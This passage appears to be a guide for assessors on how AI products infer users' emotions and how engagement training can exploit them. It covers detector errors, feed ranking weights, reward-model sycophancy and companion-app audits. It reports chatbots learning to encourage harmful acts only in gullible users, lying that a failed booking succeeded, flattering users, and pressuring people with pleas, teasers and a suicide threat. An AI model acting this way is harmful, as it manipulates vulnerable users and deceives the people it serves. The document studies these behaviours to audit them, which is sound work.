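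Training can improve a model's ability to infer a speaker's attitude from their voice. *SpeechSense* (2026) used sentences whose words gave little clue to the speaker's attitude. After training on such material, the best audio model reached 57% accuracy, compared with 27% for the best model that had only the text. Poor results from an off-the-shelf model therefore don't show how much a company could infer by training a model on its own recordings.

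### Text

The most demanding test for written messages uses the writer's own word for the feeling. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts in which people named their emotion, then removed that word and asked 14 language models to fill the gap. No model's accuracy exceeded 0.4 without worked examples. The test is harsh because it covers 251 emotion words. In one post, somebody who has just won a film role is scared that the director will discover their inexperience. The hidden word is "afraid", so a model that answered "scared" would fail an exact match. The researchers therefore also broke each word down into basic emotions, and by that measure some models captured the underlying feeling even when they missed the word.

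*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models infer emotions from real conversations. Eleven people held 200 chats with language models and marked their own emotions as they went. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to infer those emotions from the text. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalised both missed emotions and wrong guesses, the best model scored 0.141. Three human raters who tried seven of the conversations scored between 0.168 and 0.192. With so few participants, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the human scores suggest that the text often does not show what the person felt, in which case a better model would not help much.

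Models do far better when the correct answer is the one readers agree on. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) found close agreement between models' ratings and people's. In *SEER* (2025), which tests whether models can find the words in a passage that convey emotion, many models beat the average crowd worker but rarely matched the best one. A company can accurately cite results like these even if its product misjudges what a particular user feels.

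However, a companion chatbot often doesn't need to infer a user's emotions, because the user has written that they are lonely or that their mother has died. A low score for inferring hidden feelings therefore doesn't show that a product users confide in is safe.

### Behavioural traces

Typing speed, the hour of the day, long pauses and repeated returns to an old conversation might all be related to a user's mood. Katirai lists behavioural patterns among the signals used in emotion recognition, but notes that most of the field still relies on faces. An assessor should not assume that a claim to detect sadness from typing has been well tested.

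Inferences about a user's emotions are again hard to check because the log has no label for what the user felt. A user who writes at three in the morning may be distressed, on a night shift or in another time zone, and the company has to ask to find out which. It can check a prediction about whether the user will reply without asking, because the log records replies.

### Who gets misread

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups, including age groups. In a recent study, Wang tested five models on the FACES database, which holds 2,052 posed photographs of 171 adults. All five were less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on those aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but the models' worst losses were much larger. The table gives the change in accuracy from younger to older faces, in percentage points,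 and groups the models by the collection of internet photographs they were trained on (AffectNet or RAF-DB).

| | All | Neutral | Fear | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −8.6 | −11.3 | −1.9 | −13.1 | −11.4 | −12.8 | −1.1 |
| AffectNet models | −11.7 | −60.7 | 0.0 | −1.3 | +2.2 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| RAF-DB models | −16.3 | −9.7 | −37.3 | −30.5 | −18.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

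The AffectNet models classified 62% of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. In a care home, such a system would repeatedly flag residents as distressed when they were only sitting still. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) found the same confusion with older people's faces, and its baseline model also tended to mistake children's fear for surprise. Wang at least partly fixed the fault by retraining only the last layer of each network on older faces, which shrank the gap to about 4 points or less.

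*Faces of Fairness* (2025) scored several face models on four measures of unequal treatment and found the largest disparities by race. For one model, MobileNet, the average disparity was 23.8 for race, 16.6 for gender and 6.5 for age. The low figure for age seems to conflict with Wang's results. This may be because common datasets contain few older faces, so a test built from them would not show the problem.

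Skewed training data is one likely source of such errors. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that men were over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones in LAION-5B, a huge collection of internet images. Software classified the faces, so part of the skew may come from the classification.

Culture affects both how people express emotions and how others interpret those expressions. Cowen and colleagues found that many expressions were much less intense in Japan than in North America and Europe, and that a model trained on one group predicted feelings poorly in the other until they adjusted for intensity. According to Barrett and colleagues, Western researchers call a wide-eyed, gasping face fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza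 of northern Tanzania.

The evidence on disability is more limited. *Mismatching Expressions*, a January 2026 study, found that autistic and non-autistic people move their faces differently when expressing anger, happiness and sadness. This is a good reason to expect errors from software trained mostly on non-autistic faces, but the study did not measure those errors. A vendor who claims that a product works for autistic users should have test results from autistic users.

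### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly good detector of distress can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000 people use an app and 50 of them are distressed. The detector correctly flags 40 of the distressed users (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 (10%). Only about 30% of the 135 people it flags are distressed, and it misses 10 people who are.

The vendor could truthfully call this detector 89.5% accurate, since it classifies 895 of the 1,000 users correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for a rare condition, so an assessor should ask what share of the users the detector flags are in the state it is meant to detect.

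The share of flags that are right depends on how many users are distressed. If 200 of the 1,000 were distressed, the same detector would flag 160 of them and 80 calm users, so two thirds of its flags would be right. The share also depends on the detector's error rate for the group in question. Wang's AffectNet models misclassified 62% of older people's neutral faces. If the detector wrongly flagged calm users at that rate, and 50 of the 1,000 users were distressed, it would flag 589 calm users along with 40 distressed ones, and only about 6% of its flags would be right.

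### The risks of being wrong and of being right

The 95 people whom the detector wrongly flags may get unwanted sympathy from a chatbot. The harm is greater if someone with power over them, such as an employer, a teacher or a police officer, believes the result. This is partly why the EU bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Better accuracy reduces the risk of such harm.

The 40 people whom the detector correctly flags are at risk because it is right about them. The company now knows they are vulnerable and can use that knowledge to offer help or to time a subscription offer. Improving the detector from 80% to 95% would expose more of the distressed users to this risk, so a vendor can't address worries about exploitation by citing a better accuracy figure.

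A company can profit from an inaccurate distress detector. Suppose 30% of flagged users reply to a plaintive goodbye, compared with 20% of everyone else. The flag is worth money to a company that wants replies, even though 95 of the 135 people it picks out are not distressed. It would be just as useful if the company called it "segment 14" instead of "distressed". The company could also skip the emotion labels and train a model directly on who replied.

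Lubrano and colleagues found a similar separation in language models. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the eleven models at predicting which of two replies a participant would prefer, with 64.6% accuracy against 50% for guessing. At naming participants' emotions, it was statistically indistinguishable from most of the others. Across the models, skill at one task only weakly predicted skill at the other. A company may therefore be telling the truth when it says its software cannot tell how users feel, even if that software is good at working out what will keep them talking.

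## Inspecting what the system is trained to maximise

As the plaintive goodbyes showed, training can produce software that exploits loneliness even if nobody planned it. If assessors know which metric the training is meant to raise, they can often predict how the product will behave towards its users, and which users to worry about.

### A worked example: two ways to say goodnight

Suppose a companion app can answer "goodnight" with either a plain goodbye or a plea to stay. The company tunes the app to maximise the extra minutes people spend in it after saying goodnight. One user in ten is lonely. After a plain goodbye, everyone stays for 0.5 extra minutes. A plea makes lonely users stay for 6 extra minutes, but it annoys the other users, who stay for only 0.3.

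| Policy | Settled users (90%) | Lonely users (10%) | Average extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Plea for everyone | 0.3 | 6 | 0.87 |
| Plea for lonely users only | 0.5 | 6 | 1.05 |

Companies often run an A/B test before releasing a change, giving each version to a random group of users and comparing the averages. Here, pleading with everyone raises the average by 74% compared with the plain goodbye, even though nine in ten users leave sooner. If the software can identify lonely users, pleading only with them raises the average further. Most people who try the app, probably including most of its testers, will then never see a plea.

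Even with the error rates of the distress detector described earlier, pleading only with the people it flags averages 0.92 minutes, more than pleading with everyone.

Now suppose that a plea does 4 units of harm to a lonely user and none to a settled one. The company multiplies the harm by a weight, *w*, and subtracts the result from the minutes. For a lonely user, a plea scores 6 − 4*w* and a plain goodbye scores 0.5, so the goodbye scores higher only if *w* is above 1.375. At a weight of 1, the app still pleads with lonely users.

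An app that had to treat all users alike would stop pleading at any weight above 0.925, because pleading would also reduce the time settled users spend on it. At weights between 0.925 and 1.375, an app pleads with lonely users only if it can distinguish them from settled users. A company's assurance that it takes wellbeing into account is therefore of little use unless the company states the weight and explains how it measures harm.

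### How a feed scores a post

The feed score described earlier is the same kind of calculation with more outcomes. Written as a formula, it is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will take each action:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

Actions that signal displeasure, such as reporting a post, can have negative weights. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's formula covered ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. One was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, which a user may do without meaning to express a preference.

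*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 reading of X's published code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. Counting only likes and replies, a holiday photo that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An insulting post with a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.015 + 0.20 = 0.215, so it ranks higher even though the user is much less likely to like it.

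X's formula multiplies each action's predicted probability by a weight. The weights also allow for how common each action is, since a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. The weights therefore don't show that X values one reply as much as ten likes. Comparing weights alone also produced the popular but mistaken claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. To judge which actions a formula favours, an assessor needs typical probabilities as well as the weights.

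### Facebook's emoji weights

Facebook's feed is the best-documented case of a company choosing such weights and later regretting one. In 2016 it let users react to posts with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as well as "like". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that from 2017 the ranking algorithm counted each of the new reactions as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took these reactions as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression than a like would indicate.

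In 2018 Facebook introduced a ranking system called Meaningful Social Interactions, which favoured posts that got people interacting. Leaked figures in *How Facebook Fills the Feed* show that in January of that year a like earned 1 point, a reshare 5, and a text comment 15 to 30. According to a report carried by Canal Meio, the five emoji reactions had equal weight whatever the context, so a violent image that drew many angry faces could get the same boost as a post that drew hearts.

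The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* describes one employee's early warning that the change could fill feeds with more controversial than agreeable content. Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts which drew angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company eventually cut the weight to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the Post's reporting.

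A Facebook spokesperson said the company had tested several versions of the 2018 system before launch and that the system was meant to improve people's experience. That may well be true, since the formula could reward anger without anyone intending it. The documents are much weaker evidence of how much angrier people's feeds became, because nobody outside the company could compare those feeds with feeds ranked by other weights.

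### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues made that kind of comparison for Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

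The table shows the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets usually vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Participants' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

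The political tweets that the ranking selected also expressed more hostility to the other side (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about that side (−0.17). Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier, so the ranking seems to favour emotion in general, and anger most of all.

The last row of the table is the most useful for judging exploitation. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer. Participants slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, but they valued its political selections less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. So for politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

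Asking people what they want doesn't remove every problem. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by participants' stated preferences, the feed became less angry, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The audit covered only one point in time and ten tweets per feed, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. X has since replaced that ranking system with one based on the language model Grok, as PPC Land reported, so the size of the effects may have changed.

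### Changing the ranking to see what happens

An audit shows what a ranking selects, but an experiment is needed to show that a different ranking would change how people feel. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment, run on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A journal published the paper in 2025 under a new title.

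The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then for a week either moved hostile posts down the feed or added more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

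Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals that come close to zero. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling.

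In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported their emotions on a 100-point scale. Anger fell by about 5 points when hostile posts became rarer and rose by about 5 when they became more common. Sadness moved the same way by about 4 points. These changes were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. Most participants (74%) hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so a user who feels angrier because of a ranking change is unlikely to identify the cause.

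The reranking had no statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, though the differences were all in the direction that a critic of engagement ranking would expect. When the researchers added hostile posts, for instance, people reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. A larger study might have detected a small effect. The result weakens the common defence that a company cannot afford to show fewer hostile posts, and an assessor should expect a company that makes this claim to support it with test results.

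### How approval becomes a reward

Chatbots get their emotional habits by a different route, which usually runs through the second model described earlier, the one that learns which replies people prefer. Developers call it a reward model. The usual way of turning preferences into scores, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that the gap between two replies' scores determines how often people choose one over the other:

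P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people have a mild preference for an agreeable reply over a candid one, choosing it 60% of the time, the agreeable reply's score must be about 0.41 higher.

Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreeable replies into a strong tendency for a chatbot to give them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot gives the agreeable reply 20% of the time before training. With the same rater preferences and the score gap above, it gives that reply 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

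Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies then made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. So training on approval can make a chatbot more honest when the people giving approval reward honesty.

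Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. Most of it was present by the end of the stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies, before any preference training. The preference stage raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were openly documented research models, so the results may not carry over to companion apps tuned on live customers. They are still a good reason to ask a company about its example conversations as well as its ratings.

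Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models favour agreement more when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. Customers who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are always rating replies to their own messages.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Customers also tell the chatbot about themselves, whereas a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model can do with that information. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

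In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement to act on these temptations, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made most users independent people who rewarded sensible advice, and only 2% gullible or over-dependent people who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice. No one programmed this policy, which is the same kind as the "plea for lonely users only" policy in the goodbye example.

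Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot had learned to hide a software error by telling users that their booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped this lie, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather, which is harder for a filter to recognise as deception.

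The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the susceptible users' traits and decided what they would reward, so the experiment shows what a model can learn in training if such users exist, but not how many real users are like that. The result held even when the model was not told outright that a user was gullible, and harmful behaviour also emerged in another model family, Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

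Similar trade-offs appeared in later simulations where models competed for an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win approval for social media posts. Engagement rose by 7.5%, while disinformation rose by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases in a simulation, not estimates of how common such posts would be on a real platform.

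### Meta's social chatbots

The most detailed account of engagement training in a real product comes from Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal is to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages at all, and depth is the amount of engagement among those who do. Seven of eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

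Meta could not train directly on next week's engagement, so it used stand-ins. The main reward came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also built models to predict user behaviour, including whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Nie and colleagues judged these predictions of behaviour unfit as a direct training target. One reason was that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. They used the thumbs-up and "continue" predictions only to help select example replies for the model to imitate. This limits their influence, but predictions of who will keep talking still shape what the model learns.

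Version 12 shows how a reward model used as a stand-in for engagement can fail by the company's own standard. The reward model, trained on user traffic, scored Version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. Yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed, because the model had learned to raise its reward score more than engagement. Its use of emoji had also risen sharply. In response, Meta began treating a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

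Meta's process would catch a chatbot that used too many emoji, but it may not catch one that made lonely people dependent. Besides engagement and safety checks, the most significant response metrics that Nie and colleagues list cover things like length, tone, formatting and needless refusals. None of these measures how users feel after a conversation or whether they wish they had stopped sooner. The published engagement gains are also averages across users, so they could hide a result like the one in the goodbye example, though nothing in the paper shows that they do.

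### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI has said that a similar signal contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

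The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated their effect.

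OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

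By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

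A poor approval signal can do more damage when a user is in distress. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches a model to confuse supporting a person with endorsing their beliefs. It cites reports of chatbots that kept confirming users' delusions when the users said they were frightened by what they were experiencing. A thumbs-up in such a conversation would record that the user felt supported, and training would treat the conversation as a success.

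### When engagement reflects real value

Engagement still has some value as a measure, and an assessor who treats every rise in it as a sign of manipulation will condemn many ordinary improvements. People come back to products that help them, and as engagement with Meta's chatbots rose, the chatbots also improved in ways users would probably welcome. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Needless refusals in real conversations later dropped from over 20% to under 5%. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the engagement feed overall.

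Companies also rarely maximise only the minutes people spend with a product. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. Many companies track retention, the share of users who come back over weeks or months, which gives them a reason not to annoy people. In the goodbye example, an app that pleaded with every user would irritate nine in ten, and some would leave for good.

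But retention gives much less protection to the people most at risk. An app that sends pleading messages only to lonely users doesn't annoy the others, and a lonely user who has become attached may be its most loyal customer. Even anger can look like success, because angry replies add messages to the log. De Freitas and colleagues expected some users to respond to a manipulative farewell by arguing with the chatbot or correcting it.

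Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness, since people can sincerely like a reply that is bad for them, as the GPT-4o tests showed. Asking users weeks later whether the time was well spent should give a measure that is harder to game, though it misses people who have left. A company that tracks engagement, retention and delayed satisfaction, and investigates when they move in different directions, has a much stronger case than one that reports only the measures that have risen.

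### What to request from the company

An assessor cannot answer these questions from source code alone. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, readers focused on a label called "author_is_republican". Fortune (2023) reported that the code did not show how the company used such labels, and that even experienced engineers could understand little of it without the missing context. The assessor should also ask for the following records.

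- The metrics that decide whether a new version goes live, with exact definitions and time periods. The company should say which one prevails when they conflict, and give an example of a version it rejected even though engagement rose.
- Every source of reward, with its weight and the dates of any changes. For human ratings, this includes the instructions to raters, because "Which reply is more engaging?" and "Which reply is better for this person?" will train different chatbots. For customers' behaviour, it includes any prediction of whether they will reply, stay or pay, even if the company uses it only to select training examples. The example conversations themselves belong here too.
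- Logs of all relevant experiments, including failures and tests the company stopped early. They should record objections from staff and what happened to them, since at both Facebook and OpenAI somebody had noticed a problem before the company acted. A one-week test cannot show whether users become dependent over several months.
- Results by user group, with the full spread as well as the average. Useful groups include minors, new users and the heaviest users. Few companies will have a reliable label for loneliness, and they shouldn't start inferring it from everyone's messages just to complete an audit. A survey of volunteers who agree to have their answers linked to their usage would do.

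The company can also run a direct test with little effort. Shapira and colleagues' method of scoring contrasting replies works for goodbyes as well as for facts. The assessor writes several dozen conversations that end with the user saying goodbye. The user mentions being alone in some of them. The assessor then adds a plain, a warm and a pleading reply to each conversation, and the company scores all the replies with its reward model. If the pleading replies score highest, particularly for users who mention being alone, further training on that reward will tend to produce more pleading.

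## Testing how a system behaves towards emotional users

A reward model's scores suggest how a product will behave, but to find out, an assessor has to talk to the product as a customer would. The assessor chooses which users and moments to test, scripts conversations that lead up to those moments, and collects enough replies to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. People who don't know where each reply came from then code the replies, and the assessor compares the results with a control. The assessor should repeat the test after every update, because a new model can behave quite differently.

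### The farewell study

The most useful example is the study of goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues, because it measured how often companion apps send manipulative replies and what effect those replies have. The researchers first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched conversation logs for 60 parting phrases, such as "ttyl", and found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish. The share rose above 50% in the longest conversations.

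For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It started a casual conversation, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers kept the companion's next reply. They did this 200 times for each of six apps, and two researchers coded the replies for six manipulative tactics.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
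|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% | 52–66% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% | 50–64% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% | 25–37% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | 20–33% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | 9–18% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | 0–1.5% |

The study's figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that sent manipulative replies. The rate falls to 31% of all 1,200 replies when Flourish, which sent none, is included. In their abstract, De Freitas and colleagues apply the 37% to all 1,200 and call them "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote the users' messages. In their closing discussion, they round the figure up to "nearly half". HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, gives the more accurate "over one-third".

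The rate also depends on what counts as manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which many people would call ordinary politeness. An assessor who didn't count that tactic as manipulation would report a rate of 25–27% for the five apps.

### Whether the tactics work, and what they cost the company

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes, then chose one of three goodbyes to send. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional company's app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

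| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time in chat afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
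| Fear of missing out: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, based on 3.60 messages against a baseline of 0.23, but the ratio is high in large part because the baseline is close to zero. The strongest tactic gained about three messages and 82 seconds. That is trivial on one evening, but less so for someone who says goodnight to the app every day.

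In the researchers' analysis, curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" tactic, and anger explained some of the extra messages for every tactic. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

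The needy plea was the least effective of the five tactics and one of the two that most made people want to quit. The teaser, a hint that there was something left to say, was the most effective. It did not measurably damage the company on any of the outcomes, which included wanting to quit, complaining to others and thinking that the company deserved a lawsuit. A company that tracks how many users quit would therefore tend to drop the pleas and keep the teasers, and an assessor who looks only for neediness would miss the most effective tactic. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive manipulative intent, which may partly explain why a mild teaser works so well.

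The experiment didn't include a harmless question as a control. "One more thing" invites an answer, unlike a plain goodbye, so part of the difference may come from the conversation being unfinished. A question such as "What time is your train?" might also have kept people for a minute, so an assessor who repeats the experiment should include one.

The participants were also paid volunteers who had just met the companion. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it does not seem to require attachment. This result is weak evidence about guilt, which may matter far more to someone who has talked to a companion for months. The figures for quitting are also only stated intentions, from people who read about a product they had never used.

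### Choosing the users and the moments

The farewell audit tested only goodbyes from one kind of user, who made small talk and mentioned no troubles. It could not have detected an app that sends pleading messages only to lonely people. To detect this, the assessor needs pairs of user profiles that differ in one respect. In one version of a script, the user mentions that friends are waiting, and in the other, the user mentions that nobody else is at home. If the rest of the script is identical, any difference in the replies comes from that line or from chance.

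*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a fuller version, run on Replika. The researchers opened a paid account for each type of simulated person, set the companion to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend, and collected 40 dialogues before the formal tests began. Each simulated person then went through scenarios written for that person, followed by scenarios shared by all, with a limit of 15 turns. The shared scenarios allow comparisons between types of user, while the individual ones can test for problems that only some users have.

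Much of this work needs simulated users, because it would be wrong to recruit people in real distress to see whether a chatbot manipulates them. Real users are still the best guide to which moments to test. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Ten were still in one. Thirteen shared parts of their chat histories, twelve of them in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Some companions ran on general assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, and others ran on dedicated apps.

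Several of the worst replies came at moments that a test of goodnights would never reach:

- A woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.ai, and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She said this scared her, although she knew the character wasn't real.
- A man told his companion he was tired of studying. It answered that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.
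- A woman visiting her boyfriend got phone notifications from her companion, one of which asked why she was with a person and not with it.
- Another woman's companion would "block" her during arguments. She used up her free messages trying to make peace and then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, in ways that benefit the product and harm the user. Participants did not object to everything that worried the researchers. One autistic man's companion claimed that it was autistic too and had had similar trouble with its family. This was false, but he found the conversations good for his mental health and thought they were worth the $40 he paid.

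### What a sample of 16 can show

Chen and Hiniker's study can show that a behaviour occurs, and the chat excerpts make the evidence more convincing than participants' memories alone. It cannot show how common the behaviour is, because they recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, wrote to people who had posted about their relationships, and let participants choose which excerpts to share. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like chatbots, makes the same point about conversations that users post publicly.

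Even a random sample of 16 people would leave the rate very uncertain. One suicide threat among 16 people is a rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 30%. A behaviour that none of the 16 encountered could still affect one user in six.

It is also hard to tell who was responsible for a reply. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The threat shows what the platform allowed, which is serious, but it is weak evidence of how the platform's model behaves by default.

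*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) also describes a study of 16 young adults recruited in the same places. Twelve kept diaries, and one handed over a full chat log. The two papers almost certainly cover the same people, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

### How many replies to collect

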